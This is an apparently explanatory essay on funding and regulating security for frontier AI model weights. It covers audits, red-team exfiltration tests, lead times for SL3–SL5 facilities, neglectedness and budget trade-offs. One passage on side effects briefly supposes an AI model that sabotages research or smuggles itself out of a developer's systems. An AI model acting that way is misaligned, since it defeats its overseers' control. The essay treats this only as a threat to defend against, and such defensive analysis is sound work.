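The White House Accord covers more of companies' internal procedures than its length suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a two-page document, signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, that creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so companies may choose different ones. The four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* concern what models can do and how they behave, and none mentions protecting model weights from theft.

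### When rules weaken security

Governments have damaged security with badly designed rules before. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues cited American export controls on cryptography as a warning. In the 1990s these controls largely limited exported software to weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test all 1.1 trillion of them in about 18 minutes. The US had relaxed the controls by 2000, but many websites kept supporting the weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick browsers into using it.

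The history is a good argument against rules that deliberately weaken products or keep defensive tools from the people who need them, but a much weaker one against a duty to report a theft or protect a file. Still, a detailed requirement can outlast the reasons for it, so lawmakers would do well to leave technical details to standards that experts can revise.

### Resilience instead of restriction

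Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a larger part of the policy agenda. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make society more resilient to misuse instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions won't hold for long because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. A shop and a fraudster may both request a persuasive e-mail, perhaps in the same words. An e-mail provider can see that the sender is suspicious and that the link leads to a fake bank, and its defences work whichever model the fraudster used. They also warn that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure.

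Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only a short time, so restrictions can only delay the spread of a capability. This largely supports the case for focusing on resilience instead. But defenders can use the delay to build resilience, so the two approaches don't always conflict.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against limits on publishing models and weakest against audits and incident reporting. They favour incident reporting because governments can't prepare for harms they don't hear about. Resilience also needs public money, because a technical breakthrough won't fund hospitals with old computers or the volunteers who maintain free software.

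### Auditing one developer's weights

An audit of how a developer protects its weights shows why neither policy nor technical research can do the job alone. It might go like this:

1. **Get in.** The law requires the developer to meet a published standard and admit an independent auditor. Without that, the developer can choose an easy test or keep a bad result quiet.
2. **Find the copies.** The auditor compares the developer's list of copies with its storage records and backups. A forgotten copy on a researcher's test server would make the other protections irrelevant.
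3. **Check the machines.** Suppose the weights are on 2,000 servers, 20 of which run unapproved software. An auditor who inspects 50 servers at random will miss all 20 about 60% of the time. If every chip can provide signed proof of what it is running, a program can check all 2,000.
4. **Try to steal something.** A red team with an employee's login tries to send out a harmless 10-gigabyte file. Under a limit of 1 megabit a second, this should take at least 22 hours. If the file is out within a minute, the limit isn't working.
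5. **Require repairs.** The regulator sets a deadline and can fine the developer or keep the model off the market if it does nothing.

Engineers still have work to do on checking servers, because chips from different makers provide their proofs in different ways. Gekker and colleagues want a common format for these proofs and tools to verify them. Until those exist, a law that requires auditors to check every server would mostly produce signed statements from administrators. Without such a law, though, a developer that failed the check could ignore the result, even if the tools existed.

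The audit also creates a risk, since the final report shows where the developer is vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues suggest using security-cleared auditors and limiting who sees which findings, but they don't think companies should be able to cite trade secrets to keep auditors away from their riskiest systems.

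## By what arguments should one area come before another?

An audit of a developer's weights needs a law, trained auditors and chips that can prove what they are running. A funder may be able to pay for only one of these. The experts' scores help only a little with the choice, because the researchers published them without the reasons. Most published arguments about what should come first rely on one of six reasons, and these often favour different areas.

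### Fix the weakest point

Whether defenders should start with a system's weakest point depends on how the attack works. People often say they should, because a system is only as secure as that point.

Suppose a spy agency could get a model's weights by bribing an employee, with a 50% chance of success, by going through a supplier's software (30%) or by breaking into the building (10%). The chances are independent, and the company can afford to halve one of them. These figures are invented. If the agency tries all three routes and needs only one to work, its chance is

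1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 68.5%

| What the company halves | Agency tries every route | Agency must get past all three | Agency picks the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Bribery | 53% | 0.75% | 30% |
| Supplier's software | 62% | 0.75% | 50% |
| Break-in | 67% | 0.75% | 50% |

If the agency tries every route, halving the bribery risk does nine times as much good as halving the break-in risk, so it is the better buy unless it costs more than nine times as much. If the agency has to get past all three, halving any one of them halves the total risk, so the company should start with the cheapest. If the agency picks the best route, only work on bribery helps, and only until the supplier's software becomes the easier way in. When British banks introduced chip cards, fraud similarly moved to foreign cash machines and online shopping, where the chips gave no protection.

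*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay by a security researcher, rejects the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link. It argues that engineers never build a well-designed secure system as a chain. They include spare strength, as in a plane that can lose an engine and keep flying. This describes RAND's independent layers around the weights quite well, but not training methods, which can leak through any one of many conversations.

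The economist Hal Varian made a distinction that is more useful to funders in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Reliability can depend on everyone's combined effort, on whoever makes the least effort, or on whoever makes the most. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) gives examples from software: testing depends on all the testers together, one careless programmer can introduce a bug, and a good design may need only one good architect.

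The same distinction applies to AI security. Many teams can usefully search free software for flaws, but a common format for chips' proofs needs only one good team. If five companies have the same dangerous capability, its protection depends on the most careless of them, because a thief can choose which one to target. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models a similar situation as a "weakest target" game. If one company improves its security, the thief may go to a competitor instead, so the improvement helps that company much more than the public. Public money would therefore do more good by raising the minimum level of security across all five.

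In practice nobody knows figures like 50%, 30% and 10%. Gekker and colleagues suggest an easier test for confidential computing. They advise researchers to find out what stops companies from using it today, such as the difficulty of managing many keys, and to work on that before improving features that don't limit its use.

### Start early on whatever takes longest

A commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks (2025) points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance within months. Thiergart and colleagues followed this reasoning in their draft standard, which covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead and leaves the rest for later versions.

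The latest safe date to start work on a protection is the date a company needs it minus the time it takes to build. The build time is uncertain, and the date of need is much more uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues tie that date to when AI can automate AI research, and they cite two forecasts. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive said AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation. O'Brien and colleagues quote the head of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 thought AI with broadly human-level abilities was three to five years away.

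All three companies benefit if investors believe this. Brundage and colleagues cited a longer forecast, from a survey in which most AI researchers thought AI would probably outperform people at every task within fifty years. That survey predates today's language models, but some researchers still expect to wait decades. The forecasts also concern different things, since AI could automate AI research long before it could do every human job.

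The table combines two possible dates with Gekker and colleagues' estimates of how long each security level takes.

| Level | Time needed | Latest start if needed by the end of 2028 | Latest start if needed by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About 1 year | End of 2027 | End of 2039 |
| SL4 | 2–3 years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | End of 2037 to end of 2038 |
| SL5 | At least 5 years | End of 2023 | End of 2035 |

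If OpenAI is right, it is already too late to have SL5 in time. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly expects that, unless something changes, AI research will probably reach the critical level of automation before SL5 is ready. Its task force is trying to prevent that. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said the task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years. Ten months later the target was 2028 or 2029, a slight delay at most.

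The best reply is that a long construction time is a reason to start something early only if it is worth building. Facilities planned far ahead are also the most likely to be out of date when they open, because AI hardware changes quickly. As a compromise, Nevo proposes that the government start with a feasibility study and small pilot centres that run finished models. In an emergency, the centres could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need the strongest protection.

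Not knowing how long research will take is a good reason to start it soon. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in an isolated area and screen it for poisoned material, but they acknowledge that reliable screening would take research breakthroughs. Nobody can estimate how long those will take, unlike the construction of a shielded room. The case for starting this research soon is stronger because it costs far less than a building.

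### Pay for what companies won't

Brundage and colleagues expected defences to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits existing incentives. If they were right, such defences will mostly succeed without public money, which should go to the rest.

In the *Economics* chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson attributes many security failures to bad incentives more than to technical errors. The Institute for Progress (2025) told the US government that AI companies' underinvestment in protection against state hackers was "a clear market failure". Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

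This argument works better for single projects than for whole areas. For example, Gekker and colleagues report that some customers already insist on confidential computing because they want proof that the AI company's staff can't read their data. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it together, and so are Amazon and Anthropic, so a charity that paid for the same work would add little. But current efforts focus on running finished models, and training needs protection too. A common format for the proofs that chips produce would help everyone, so no single chipmaker has much reason to pay for it. Public money would do more good there.

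However, if companies have no incentive to use a defence, research on it may achieve nothing. For example, a better version of the monitoring software that OpenAI left switched off in July 2026 wouldn't have helped. Where incentives are the problem, a rule or a subsidy may have to come before the research, or at least alongside it. But companies that expect a subsidy may put off spending their own money.

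### Go where few people are working

A newcomer usually achieves more in a field with three researchers than in one with three thousand. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without better guidance, funders may favour the most visible laboratories and fashionable approaches over less publicised work that could do more good.

Neglectedness is hard to measure. Suppose one area has a single project with 200 engineers, and another has five projects with two people each. Under Gekker and colleagues' formula, a newcomer would get credit for half the value of the first area but only a sixth of the value of the second, even though the first has 20 times as many people.

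Counting the people who work on a subject is a better way to judge how neglected it is. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* reports that the speaker's own small community grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in two years, and that the speaker expected the number to double soon. Such growth creates another problem, because a subject can stop being neglected before a two-year grant runs out.

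Dividing the value equally also assumes that each new team takes a share from the others. This assumption is roughly right if the field needs one good design, because a tenth team will probably duplicate the work of the other nine. It is wrong for reviewing free software, where a tenth team can review programs the others haven't touched. In a very young field, the first teams may even make later ones more productive by building tools that everyone can use.

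An area may also be neglected for good reason, for instance because capable people tried it and gave up. So a funder should find out why it is neglected before paying for work on it.

Crowded areas can also contain neglected projects. Many companies are working on AI that writes secure code, and Gekker and colleagues think that tools from companies with frontier models may eventually outperform any specialised tool a small team could build. They therefore see more lasting value in tests and datasets that show whether AI-written code is getting safer. These stay useful whichever company builds the best tool.

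### Count the side effects

Some security research also helps attackers. Gekker and colleagues suggest holding contests in which one team designs a service and another attacks it, then using the results to train models to write safer code. But records of successful attacks could also be used to train a model to attack. Nevo wants the US government to help chipmakers adopt the government's anti-tamper technology, but he acknowledges that the government has considered some of it too sensitive to share. That is understandable, because a protection is easier to defeat once people know how it works.

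One defence can also interfere with another. Confidential computing stops a dishonest technician from copying the weights, but it can also keep investigators from seeing what happened during a break-in. Gekker and colleagues list uncertainty about this as one reason companies may not adopt confidential computing.

Other side effects concern who gains power. Brundage and colleagues thought that cheap, widely available defences would most likely come from the technology giants, whose customers would then depend on them even more, or from non-profit groups such as Mozilla. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies find their own ways to monitor the computing used for AI. This monitoring could reveal a dangerous secret project, but it would also give the agencies, which work in secret, more information about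 everyone else.

A project's side effects can also count in its favour. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft with foreign states in mind, but they say the same defences largely work against an AI model that tries to sabotage research or smuggle itself out. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects against both spies and the model itself, which strengthens the case for it over a measure that only stops spies, such as checking employees' foreign contacts.

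Nearly all security knowledge has some use for attackers, so a funder who rejected every project with a harmful side effect would have almost nothing to fund. Changing how a project works is usually better than dropping it, for instance by giving maintainers the results first or letting an outside body inspect whoever gains power from it. A project should rank lower only if no version of it avoids the harm.

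### Leave the research to AI

If AI systems will soon do most technical research, paying people to do it now may be a waste. Research that costs $10 million today might cost almost nothing in three years. The money would then do more good in areas that AI can't speed up as easily, such as construction, vetting, legislation and diplomacy.

Suppose a secure data centre takes five years, with two for research and three for building, testing and hiring. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the project still takes 3.2 years, and even instant research would only reduce that to three. These numbers are invented, but they show why faster research makes the slow physical and institutional work relatively more important.

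The Institute for Progress recommends several projects of this kind in its report on automated AI research, including a data centre designed so that others can verify what its computers are doing. But it also wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to start research programmes on verification, so it evidently doesn't think all the research can wait.

One reason not to wait for AI models to do security research is that those models need protection too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that as models take over important security engineering, a successful attack on one could compromise its work. Someone who tampered with one widely used model might weaken every defence it designed. Work on poisoned data, on protecting weights and on supervising agents therefore has to come before companies hand research over to AI, because otherwise they would have to trust the models to check themselves.

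People also have to approve and install what the models produce. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's search shows how quickly that can become the bottleneck. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who first have to evaluate the tools and get permission to use them. Research on faster testing and approval would help whether people or models write the patches.

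Formal verification, secure code generation and finding flaws could probably wait the longest, since AI is already good at writing code and computers can check much of the result. Deterrence, vetting, audits and legal powers would stay mostly with people. An AI system could quickly draft a threat of sanctions, but the threat works only if other governments believe officials would carry it out.

All of this depends on forecasts of when AI will become a good researcher. If that takes 15 more years, a field that stopped training people in 2026 would have wasted most of that time. It seems reasonable to spend less on technical work that AI might soon do cheaply, but not to abandon it.

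### One set of facts, two budgets

Two funders can agree on everything so far and still rank projects differently. Both accept all the invented figures below, in which points measure how much harm a project prevents.

| Project | Cost | Points if finished | Most that $10 million could achieve | Most that $1 billion could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident drills | $1 million | 8 | 8 | 8 |
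| Common format for chips' proofs | $4 million | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Patching free software | Up to $100 million, at 2 points per million | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Tamper-resistant AI chip | $300 million, with no benefit for less | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Pilot secure data centre | $500 million, with no benefit for less | 600 | 0 | 600 |

A charity with $10 million would put the common format first, followed by patching and drills. The chip and the data centre would come last, because $10 million would cover only a thirtieth of the chip, and an unfinished chip protects nothing. A government with $1 billion would put the data centre first, then the chip, and the drills last. The charity's best plan is to pay for the drills and the common format and spend the remaining $5 million on patching, for a total of 42 points. The government could finish all five projects for $905 million, though full-scale SL5 facilities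 would still far exceed its budget.

Even so, funding projects in order of rank does not always achieve the most. If the government's budget fell to $500 million, it would do better to drop the data centre, its highest-ranked project, and finish the other four. Those four would bring 682 points for $405 million, whereas the budget could otherwise pay only for the data centre, which would bring 600.

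Real funders differ in their powers as well as their budgets. A charity can't impose sanctions or open classified files, so deterrence ranks low for it, however important deterrence is. But it can pay for work that changes what a government does. Suppose a $1 million feasibility study raised the chance that the government funds the chip from zero to 5%. The study would be worth 22.5 points on average, more per dollar than anything in the table. But the 5% would be a guess, probably made by the people who want to write the study.
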